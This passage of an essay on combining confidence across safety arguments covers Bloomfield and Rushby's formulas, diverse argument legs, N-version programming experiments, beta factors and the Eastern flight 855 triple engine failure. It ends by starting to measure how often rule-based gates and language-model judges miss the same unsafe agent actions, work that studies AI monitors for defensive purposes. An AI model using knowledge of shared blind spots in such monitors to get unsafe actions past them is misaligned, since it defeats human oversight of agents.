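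Another counterexample shows the opposite problem, in which the combined confidence is too low. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies beliefs when an argument needs all its premises to hold. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 20 hazards. They set confidence that engineers had adequately mitigated each hazard at certain for four, "very high" for 13 and "high" for three. The method returned "very low" confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same rating to a system for which mitigation was certain for 19 hazards and had almost no evidence for the other. A regulator therefore could not set a threshold that would accept the ordinary system and reject the one with an obvious gap.

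### The objection that every large case looks worthless

If each additional claim lowers the result, a thorough safety case will score worse than a superficial one. Barrett and colleagues make this complaint about both the product and the sum of doubts. With the sum, confidence can quickly reach zero, and the assessor can then no longer use it to compare versions of the argument.

Part of the problem is the numbers people enter. Suppose a team is 95% confident in a claim and divides it into ten parts that must all be true. To be consistent, it must be at least as confident in each part as in the whole. If the parts are independent, 99.5% confidence in each gives a product of about 95%. The product falls to about 60% only if the team gives every part the same 95% it gave the whole. A longer safety case may also score lower because it includes doubts that a shorter one left out, which means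 the shorter one received too much confidence. But this defence of multiplication requires people to distinguish reliably between 95% and 99.5%, and there is little reason to think they can when judging how an organisation will behave in an emergency.

Bloomfield and Rushby now largely accept the objection. They write in their December 2025 report that both formulas make confidence in the top claim very low and barely reflect the argument's structure. They no longer recommend either for general use, but keep both as supplementary checks that can show where to investigate further. Instead, the assessor chooses a formula based on how the subclaims are related. The table below gives their results for the same three confidences as before, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

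| How the subclaims are related | Formula for confidence in the parent claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and the argument needs them all | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of the conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| They cover separate, equal shares of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
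| They cover separate, unequal shares | Weighted average (weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3) | 0.86 |
| They address the same problems and overlap completely | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
| They address the same problems independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

None of the results equals the minimum, 0.80. The first three rows are all below it, as they must be if the argument needs every subclaim. The last two rows are for diverse arguments that each support the same claim, so an extra argument can raise confidence. (Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865 for the weighted average, but their weights give 0.86.)

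The two averages are harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%. They then multiply this by their 99% confidence that the list is complete and its items don't overlap, which gives 89.6%. This calculation is correct if the system will meet exactly one of the three situations and the parent claim is that it will be safe in that one. If the parent claim is that the system can cope with all three, confidence can't be higher than 80%.

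Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for arguments about the components of a larger system, where the conclusion often requires every component to work. They also use an average in a software testing example, with 99% confidence that the specification is correct, 97% that the software passed its tests and 92% that the test oracle is correct. The average is 96%, but the argument appears to need all three claims, because a passed test is weak evidence if the oracle is wrong. If the claims were independent, the confidence that all three hold would be their product, 88%. They acknowledge that the average leaves out the real dependencies in this example, and then model them with a Bayesian network.

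Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence against Graydon and Holloway is that they calculate confidence only after judging the argument to be logically sound. An assessor would not accept a claim with 5% confidence as true, so work on the case would stop until somebody had corrected it. This deals with the faulty proof about hazard 20, but it is less convincing for a claim that is weak but still credible. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 80% in the other. An assessor might well accept all 20 as true. The average is then 98%, although confidence that all 20 are true can be at most 80%, and the product is 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the probabilities will reveal claims that are true but less certain than the others. This works if the assessor checks each claim's figure, but not if the assessor sees only the average.

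Bloomfield and Rushby always multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so confidence in the conclusion can't exceed it. In a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, reducing confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. With 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would lower it from 76.5% to 0.09%.

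Bloomfield and Rushby also still count small doubts in one part of their method. When an automated analysis tool cannot settle a question about the code, a person has to review it and may make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such doubts might be acceptable but a hundred would not be, even though each is minor. Summing doubts relies on the same reasoning, so an assessor who uses a more generous formula for the rest of the argument needs a reason to think that the doubts there don't accumulate in the same way.

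Bloomfield and Rushby's March 2026 revision of the report presents the calculation as an additional tool. Their main criteria are still whether the argument is logically sound and whether it survives a deliberate search for objections. Many practitioners would give numbers even less weight. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

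Diemert and colleagues describe one alternative, in which the team lists the reasons for doubting a claim and reports how many it has resolved, such as 18 out of 20. This does not mean the claim has a 90% probability of being true, and either of the two remaining doubts could defeat the conclusion if it concerns a required premise. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a new calculation that passes separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty from one claim to the next.

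## Several separate arguments for the same safety claim

An assessor who doubts one argument can ask for a different argument for the same conclusion. Engineers call each argument a leg. Suppose a team wants to show that the software protecting a reactor fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the software has to act. One leg could be a test in which the software handles thousands of simulated demands without failing. Another could be formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires. An extra leg is supposed to raise confidence in the conclusion, whereas each extra premise that an argument needs lowers it.

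### Legs in defence and nuclear practice

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe several ways engineers have built such arguments. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested one leg of logical proof and one of statistical testing. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished software. Guidance on air traffic software paired a complex main leg with a deliberately simple one, meant to compensate for the main leg's weaknesses. Sometimes the legs differ only in the people involved, and two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other.

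Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects two legs for computer-based safety systems. According to its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the operator should demonstrate "production excellence", meaning high quality at every stage from specification to commissioning. People independent of the supplier should also examine the finished product, preferably using different methods. If one leg is stronger, ONR may ask less of the other, but both must be sound. Finding many faults in the independent examination also casts doubt on the production leg. The operator must then correct them and look for similar errors elsewhere.

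ONR therefore doesn't let a strong leg make up for an unsound one. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and reject the idea that an assessor who dislikes one leg can rely on the other instead.

### The case for quoting the weakest leg

Two arguments for the same claim combine like the two smoke alarms, since either is enough alone. If one has a 95% chance of establishing the claim and the other has a 90% chance, the combined confidence is at least 95%, even if the weaker argument succeeds only when the stronger one does. An assessor who uses the weakest argument's figure would report 90%, which is too low.

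Overlap can matter greatly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two legs at 49% each. Treating them as independent gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Quoting the weakest leg gives 49%, which is safe whatever the overlap.

However, this defence of the rule requires the stated confidences to be right, and separate investigators can all be overconfident. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of Henrion and Fischhoff's study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overstated the accuracy of their estimates, even though laboratories around the world could check each other's work.

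### Doubt about a leg's assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood divide the doubt about a leg into doubt about its evidence and doubt about its assumptions. If software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, the team can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The remaining 1% is doubt about the evidence, because less reliable software could have passed by luck. The calculation also assumes that the tests represent the demands of real use, which the team may also doubt.

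Let α be the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumptions are true, and p the doubt about the assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, which gives

doubt from one leg ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

If α and p are both 1%, the limit is 1.99%, about twice what the test result suggests. More testing reduces α, but the limit never falls below p. A second leg with different assumptions can reduce this remaining doubt.

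For two similar legs, let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs give no more confidence than one, then

doubt from two legs ≤ α(1 − r) + r.

Suppose α and p are both 10%, so each leg alone gives 81% confidence.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are false only together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
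| 0% (they are never false together) | 90% |

(Bloomfield and Littlewood derive this formula for assumptions that can't both be true, which is inconsistent with only 10% doubt about each. The formula still holds under the condition stated here.)

Quoting the figure for the weakest leg is safe if that figure is 81%. A team that forgets about its assumptions will quote 90% for each leg, so the minimum is also 90%, which is too high in every row but the last. Taking the minimum does not correct this because the same omission has raised both figures.

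Combining different kinds of argument can give more confidence. In this model, a successful proof is conclusive if the specification is right, so with 10% doubt about the specification, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the testing argument, which gives 81% alone, raises confidence to 98.1% if the two arguments' assumptions are independent, but confidence stays at 90% if their assumptions can only be false together.

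Bloomfield and Littlewood consider it unreasonable to assume independence here. A team that discovers its tests did not represent real use should also trust its specification less, because it understands the system less well than it thought. They suggest that engineers might choose arguments whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together, but expect such arguments to need more evidence.

### Littlewood and Wright's network

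Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a testing leg and a verification leg with a Bayesian belief network. It has six variables:

- the system's true probability of failing on a demand
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle, which judges the test results, is correct
- whether the system passes verification
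- whether the tests show any failures
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The specification links the two legs. The team verifies the program against it, and an incorrect specification makes both the system and the oracle more likely to be faulty. Littlewood and Wright also pessimistically assume that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure. They then calculate the doubt that remains after the best possible results, a successful verification and no test failures.

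In one set of examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The table shows the remaining doubt, meaning the probability that the system fails on more than one demand in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright report the figures in the middle row, and the other rows come from putting different degrees of dependence into their formula.

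| Specification and oracle | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Both correct 70% of the time, both incorrect 10% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Always correct or incorrect together | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

Even in the top row, multiplying the two single-leg doubts would give 0.8%, a quarter of the correct figure. The assessor was 79% confident in the system before seeing any evidence. Both single-leg figures include that initial confidence, so multiplying the doubts counts it twice.

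In the bottom row, adding a successful verification to a successful test raises the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%. That is still less doubt than verification alone leaves, so it would be safe to quote the weaker leg's figure but not the stronger leg's.

In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt and both together leave 4.5%, a reduction of almost two thirds. They describe the dependence between specification and oracle as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they print give −0.075. With those probabilities, the oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and only 38% if it is right, which is hard to believe when engineers derive the oracle from the specification. With a positive covariance of the same size, their formula gives 9.1% doubt from both legs, so the second leg removes only about a quarter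 of the doubt.

### How good news can lower confidence

A simpler invented case shows how a second favourable result can weaken a safety claim. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 systems, of which 900 are safe. Two strict checks each independently reject half of the safe systems for harmless reasons. Both checks rely on a specification that overlooks one kind of fault, so they approve the same 40 unsafe systems and reject the other 60.

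Each check alone approves 450 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, which justifies 91.8% confidence that a system it approves is safe. Only 225 safe systems pass both checks, but the same 40 unsafe ones do. Confidence in a system that passes both is therefore 84.9%, which is lower than either check gives alone and lower than the 90% the regulator started with.

Confidence falls because the second check removed half of the safe systems from the approved group and none of the unsafe ones. It let no additional unsafe systems through, so the theorem about adding a gate still holds. In general, a second favourable result lowers confidence if, among systems that passed the first check, unsafe ones are more likely than safe ones to pass the second.

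This is consistent with the rule that two legs are at least as good as the stronger one, because that rule concerns the chance that each leg succeeds given everything the assessor now knows. The 91.8% was right for a regulator who had seen only one result. Passing the other check made it more likely that the system had the overlooked fault, so the regulator should have revised the figure for the first check as well. A team that calculates confidence in each leg separately and then takes the minimum leaves out this revision.

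Littlewood and Wright found similar effects with a single argument leg. In one example, an assessor starts with 99.6% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence falls to 66.8%. The assessor initially expected even a system built to a correct specification to fail typically about once in 2,500 demands, or around seven times in these tests. Seeing no failures therefore suggests that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is missing them. Doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%, and doubt about the specification rises too because the two tend to be wrong together.

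In another example, two legs each raise confidence when used alone. The assessor starts at 80.0% confidence. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the verification result to the test result multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

This happens mainly because of the verification result, although Littlewood and Wright trace it to the tests. The tests slightly increase doubt about the oracle, which raises doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%. The successful verification then raises it to 3.7%. The assessor believes that a system built to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of being perfect, and that an imperfect one would almost never pass verification against that specification. Every system passes against an incorrect specification, so a pass is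 much more likely if the specification is wrong.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs in this last example, which include near certainty at the start that the specification is correct. They present their results as possibilities rather than predictions. The smaller reversal in the table requires beliefs that are less unusual, but it still requires the specification and the oracle to be very closely linked, and it depends on the pessimistic assumption that an incorrect specification lets every system pass.

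They found no case in which adding a supportive testing leg to a supportive verification leg lowered confidence, and they conjecture that their model doesn't allow one. If they are right, two supportive legs in this model never give less confidence than the weaker leg alone. They also prove that failure-free tests can't reduce confidence in the claim that a system is perfect, because a perfect system is certain to pass them.

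### Two legs at 95% and 90%

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) both support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. An assessor is 95% confident in the testing argument and 90% confident in the analysis argument. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

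The argument also has a side-claim that the legs are diverse and independent enough. The assessor is 90% confident in this, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by that figure, as they do for any side-claim, to get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But 89.5% is below the 95% from testing alone, and even slightly below the weaker leg, so an assessor who took this literally would do better to discard the static analysis.

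The law of total probability shows what has gone wrong. Let x be the confidence in the claim if the side-claim is false. Then

confidence = 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × x.

Multiplying by 90% sets x to zero, which treats a failure of independence as proof that the program contains unreachable code. If the legs merely overlap, the stronger one still provides its full support, so x is 0.95 and the total is 0.8955 + 0.095 = 99.05%. The combination is better than testing alone whenever x is above about 55%.

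Confidence is 89.5% only if a failure of the side-claim voids both legs and leaves no other reason to believe the claim. This could happen if both teams examined the wrong version of the program. But the 95% for testing would then be too high as well, because it would apply only in the 90% of scenarios where the side-claim was true. Testing alone would give 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and static analysis alone 81%. Adding static analysis to testing would therefore still raise confidence from 85.5% to 89.5%.

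The assessor therefore has to state what happens to each leg if the side-claim is false. "The legs are independent" and "both teams examined the right program" can each have 90% confidence, but the resulting confidence in the safety claim is 99.05% for the first and 89.5% for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different assumptions about dependence when the true relationship is unknown, which would also reveal this difference.

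### A channel that might be perfect

Under some conditions, an assessor can justify multiplying. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a protection system with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. At Sizewell B, the primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design is perfect, meaning it will never cause a critical failure.

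Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. It would be wrong to multiply their failure probabilities, because some demands are harder than others and tend to defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that A fails on a demand, pA, by the probability that B is imperfect, pB. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

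This works because imperfection is a fixed property of B and doesn't vary from demand to demand. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail too, whereas a fault somewhere in B is no evidence about whether the present demand is hard. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does, so that they don't have to estimate how often it fails.

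The formula treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the plant well or badly. pA and pB are 0.0002 and 0.002 if they understood it well, and 0.0018 and 0.018 if they understood it badly. The averages of pA and pB are 0.001 and 0.01, with a product of 0.00001, but the average of the two possible products is 0.0000164, 64% higher.

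Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding an allowance, C, for faults common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the safety requirements. The bound is then approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. The minimum bound, based on channel A alone, would be one in 1,000. Reducing pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each would cut their product by a factor of 1,000 but only halve the total, because C would remain. They acknowledge that assessors have no experience of estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect.

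Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels continues to cause difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't require the beliefs to be independent. The assessor multiplies the claimed limits and adds the doubts. With 95% confidence that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confidence that pB is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The weakest-of-several rule would give 90%, which is too high unless pB is above its limit whenever pA is. This argument depends on both claims, even though the channels are redundant.

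## Why safeguards built separately fail together

Two teams can make the same mistake without communicating. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards assumes that such shared mistakes occur no more often than chance predicts. Researchers tested this assumption on software in the 1980s. Designers hoped to build very reliable systems from ordinary programs through N-version programming. In this method, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output.

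### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

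Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed at once. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply joint failures on only about 127 cases.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. The table below gives Knight and Leveson's counts of separate and joint failures for the five named pairs, and the other figures are derived from their results.

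| Programs | Separate failures | Joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 | 2,297 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 1,149 |
| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0.7 | 0 | 71 |
| Average of all 351 pairs | 702 each | 0.36 | 13 | 119 |

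Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives a nearly correct estimate of how often both fail for programs 6 and 22, but for programs 8 and 20 the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Program 20 failed on every case where program 8 failed, so adding it as a backup to program 8 would have prevented none of those failures.

No pair of programs failed together more often than the more reliable of the two failed overall, and programs 8 and 20 failed together exactly that often. This limit had to hold because the separate and joint counts come from the same million cases. The acceptance tests alone would have been a poor source for the individual failure rates used to set the limit. All 27 programs passed their 200 tests, including program 22, which later failed 9,656 times, and passing 200 tests only supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on a program's failure rate.

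Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. One arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Programmers can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

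Using several programs still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from about 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

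### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the results of a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also thought a task with a six-page specification left little room for diversity, and pointed to a UCLA study with a 64-page specification in which identical faults were rare.

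Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The average failure rate in one of those experiments was 0.27, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its test cases may have been unusually hard. They had kept their specification short so that programmers could choose their own designs, whereas the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail. The UCLA study had also counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input, so a low count of identical faults is weak evidence that programs fail independently.

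Joseph's more substantial objection was that if two of three programs fail but produce different wrong outputs, neither output wins the vote, so the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. Who is right depends on the system. In a Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red, so two different errors on the same input are safe. An aircraft's flight controls may have no comparable safe state to default to when programs disagree.

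The conclusion about independence has held up well. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence, and Kelly was one of the researchers. Neither experiment shows how much failures would overlap between large programs written by professionals. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows how teams working in complete isolation can write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

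Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let t(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from them fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is t(x) × t(x). Knowing that one program fails on x tells an engineer nothing more about the other, because t(x) already accounts for the difficulty of x. In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of t² over all the inputs that arrive. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

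P(both fail) = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that arrives is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think equal difficulty is unlikely in most applications. For instance, a routine radar reading would have to be just as likely as three points in a line to make a program fail.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with t = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with t = 0.1. Each program's average failure rate is

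0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.

Multiplying two such rates gives about 0.00012. But out of a million inputs, 900,000 are easy and cause about one joint failure, while 100,000 are hard and cause 1,000. The true joint rate is therefore about 0.0010, which is more than eight times the product but still well below the minimum bound of 0.0109.

When one program fails in this example, the input has a 92% chance of being a hard one. The second program then has about a 9% chance of failing too, compared with 1.1% across all inputs. Multiplying the programs' failure rates therefore underestimates how often they fail together, and the error grows with each added program. Three programs fail together on about 0.01% of inputs, 77 times the product of their failure rates.

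Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much variation in difficulty between inputs could matter for a system that uses a majority vote. In their example, a single program fails with probability 0.0002 on average, and the system must fail with probability below one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but with realistic variation in difficulty it takes 17. Adding programs can even make failure more likely on a hard input. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail on it 64.8% of the time. A system that fails only when all three programs fail would fail on it 21.6% of the time.

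Cost used to discourage people from writing 17 versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions now that language models have made programs cheap to write. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to these programs too, and the variance in difficulty across inputs could be large if one model writes every version and they tend to fail on the same inputs.

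A company can't use the formula to calculate the joint failure rate of its own two programs, because the formula gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have written. Any particular pair could be better or worse, as the table above shows. Estimating t(x) would also require many independently written programs for the same task. Testing can't easily establish the joint failure rate either when the programs are very reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion inputs. It would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such levels of reliability.

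### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, tA(x) or tB(x), and the joint failure rate becomes

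P(both fail) = (mean of tA) × (mean of tB) + covariance of tA and tB.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a company screens files with two malware scanners. One compares each file with a list of known malware, and the other runs the file in isolation and records what it does. Out of a million malicious files, 100,000 are too new to be on most lists, and a different 100,000 stay inactive when first opened. The first kind of scanner misses 10% of the new files and 0.1% of the rest, and the second kind misses 10% of the inactive files and 0.1% of the rest.

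Each scanner misses 10,900 files, the same failure rate as in the previous example. If their failures were independent, 119 files would get past both. Only about 21 do: ten new files, ten inactive ones and one other. With two list-based scanners, about 1,001 files would get past both. Multiplying the rates therefore overestimates the risk for the mixed pair and underestimates it for the matching pair. The minimum gives 10,900 for both pairs, which is safe but doesn't help the company choose between them.

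These figures depend on the new files and the inactive files being different. If they were the same, the mixed pair would do no better than the matching one. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted faults, which Littlewood and colleagues consider rather contrived.

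Using different methods can also increase the risk if one of them is poor. Suppose the company replaced the second scanner with one that missed 20% of files of every kind. Its misses would be unrelated to the first scanner's, but 2,180 files would get past both, more than twice as many as with two list-based scanners.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether the benefits of diverse software outweigh its drawbacks. Airbus used deliberately different methods for the flight control software of its A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, and those errors would affect every version of the software.

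### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers often summarise dependence with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that comes from a common cause, meaning one fault or condition that makes several components fail together. If two similar components each fail with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

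Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start on one demand in 1,000. Engineers estimate that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share (β = 5%). In a million demands, each pump fails 1,000 times, and 50 of those failures have a shared cause. The other 950 failures of each pump coincide about once. The pumps therefore fail together about 51 times, compared with about once if their failures were independent and an upper bound of 1,000 from taking the minimum of their failure rates. A third pump in the same room would hardly help, because the same 50 events would disable it too.

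The formula gives the product of the failure rates when β is zero and their minimum when β is 100%. A value in between that is right on average may be badly wrong for a particular pair. Across all of Knight and Leveson's programs, the average pair has a β of about 1.8%. With that value, the formula would predict about six shared failures for programs 8 and 20, but they shared 323.

### Eastern Air Lines flight 855

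On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau lost all three engines over the sea. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the cause to routine maintenance the night before.

Each engine had a master chip detector, a magnetic probe that catches metal particles in the oil, an early sign of wear. After a series of engine problems, the manufacturer had recommended in 1981 that airlines inspect these detectors about every 25 flight-hours instead of every 250. Each inspection involved removing the detector and fitting a replacement, which needed O-ring seals to stop oil from leaking.

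The airline's instructions told mechanics to fit new seals every time, but the two mechanics on duty had always collected detectors from the foreman's office with the seals already on. That night the office cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three detectors from the stock room. They came in sealed packages with tags marking them as serviceable, but they had no seals. He fitted two by feel in the headlights of a tug, his colleague fitted the third, and neither checked for seals.

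A leak test should have caught the mistake. The mechanics turned each engine with its starter for about ten seconds and saw no oil. The instructions gave no minimum time, and the airline's later tests indicated that a leak would take about 20 seconds to become visible.

The aircraft took off at 8:56 with 172 people on board. At about 9:15, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the second engine, so the crew shut it down and turned back towards Miami. Eight minutes later, the gauges showed no oil in any of the engines. The crew told air traffic control that the readings were probably faulty, since the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions".

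The crew considered a common cause only for the gauges. The flight engineer asked maintenance staff whether the instruments shared a power source, then checked the circuit breaker and found nothing wrong. The NTSB judged this reasoning logical. Faulty gauges were fairly common, no aircraft of this type had ever lost all its oil in this way, and nobody had told the crew about earlier problems with the detectors.

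Engine 3 failed at 9:28 and engine 1 at 9:33. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet while passengers put on life vests and prepared for a landing in the sea. The crew restarted engine 2 on the third attempt. It had suffered little damage because they had shut it down early. They landed in Miami at 9:46, and nobody was hurt.

In the previous 20 months, the airline had recorded 12 incidents involving missing or badly fitted detectors or seals, though none had stopped more than one engine. The airline and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, mostly blamed individual mechanics. They disciplined or retrained them and didn't ask whether the same mistake could affect all three engines on one night.

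Multiplying failure rates would have been badly misleading here. In 1982, the airline's shutdown rate for this type of engine was 0.27 per 1,000 flight-hours. If that is the rate for a single engine, and engines fail independently, all three would fail in the same hour about once in 50 billion hours. Taking the minimum instead gives about once in 3,700 hours. That figure was also wrong for this flight, but the fault was in the shutdown rate rather than in taking the minimum. The rate did not apply to an aircraft that had left Miami without seals in any of its engines, since each was almost certain to run out of oil. It also left out shutdowns caused by chip detectors, the problem that caused the accident.

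If the mechanics had replaced only one detector that night, the same omission would have affected only one engine. The airline instead made it harder to leave out the seals and easier to detect when they were missing. It began supplying the seals in a separate package attached to each detector, and required mechanics to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds when checking for leaks.

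## How far the errors of AI safety checks coincide

Fixed rules and language models work very differently, so a company might expect them to miss different unsafe actions. Recent measurements support this expectation much better than they support the same expectation about two language models made by different firms.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang ran five gates on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a gate should block. One gate was the set of 174 fixed rules mentioned earlier, which search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The judges received each action without its human-written description, because the descriptions often named the threat.

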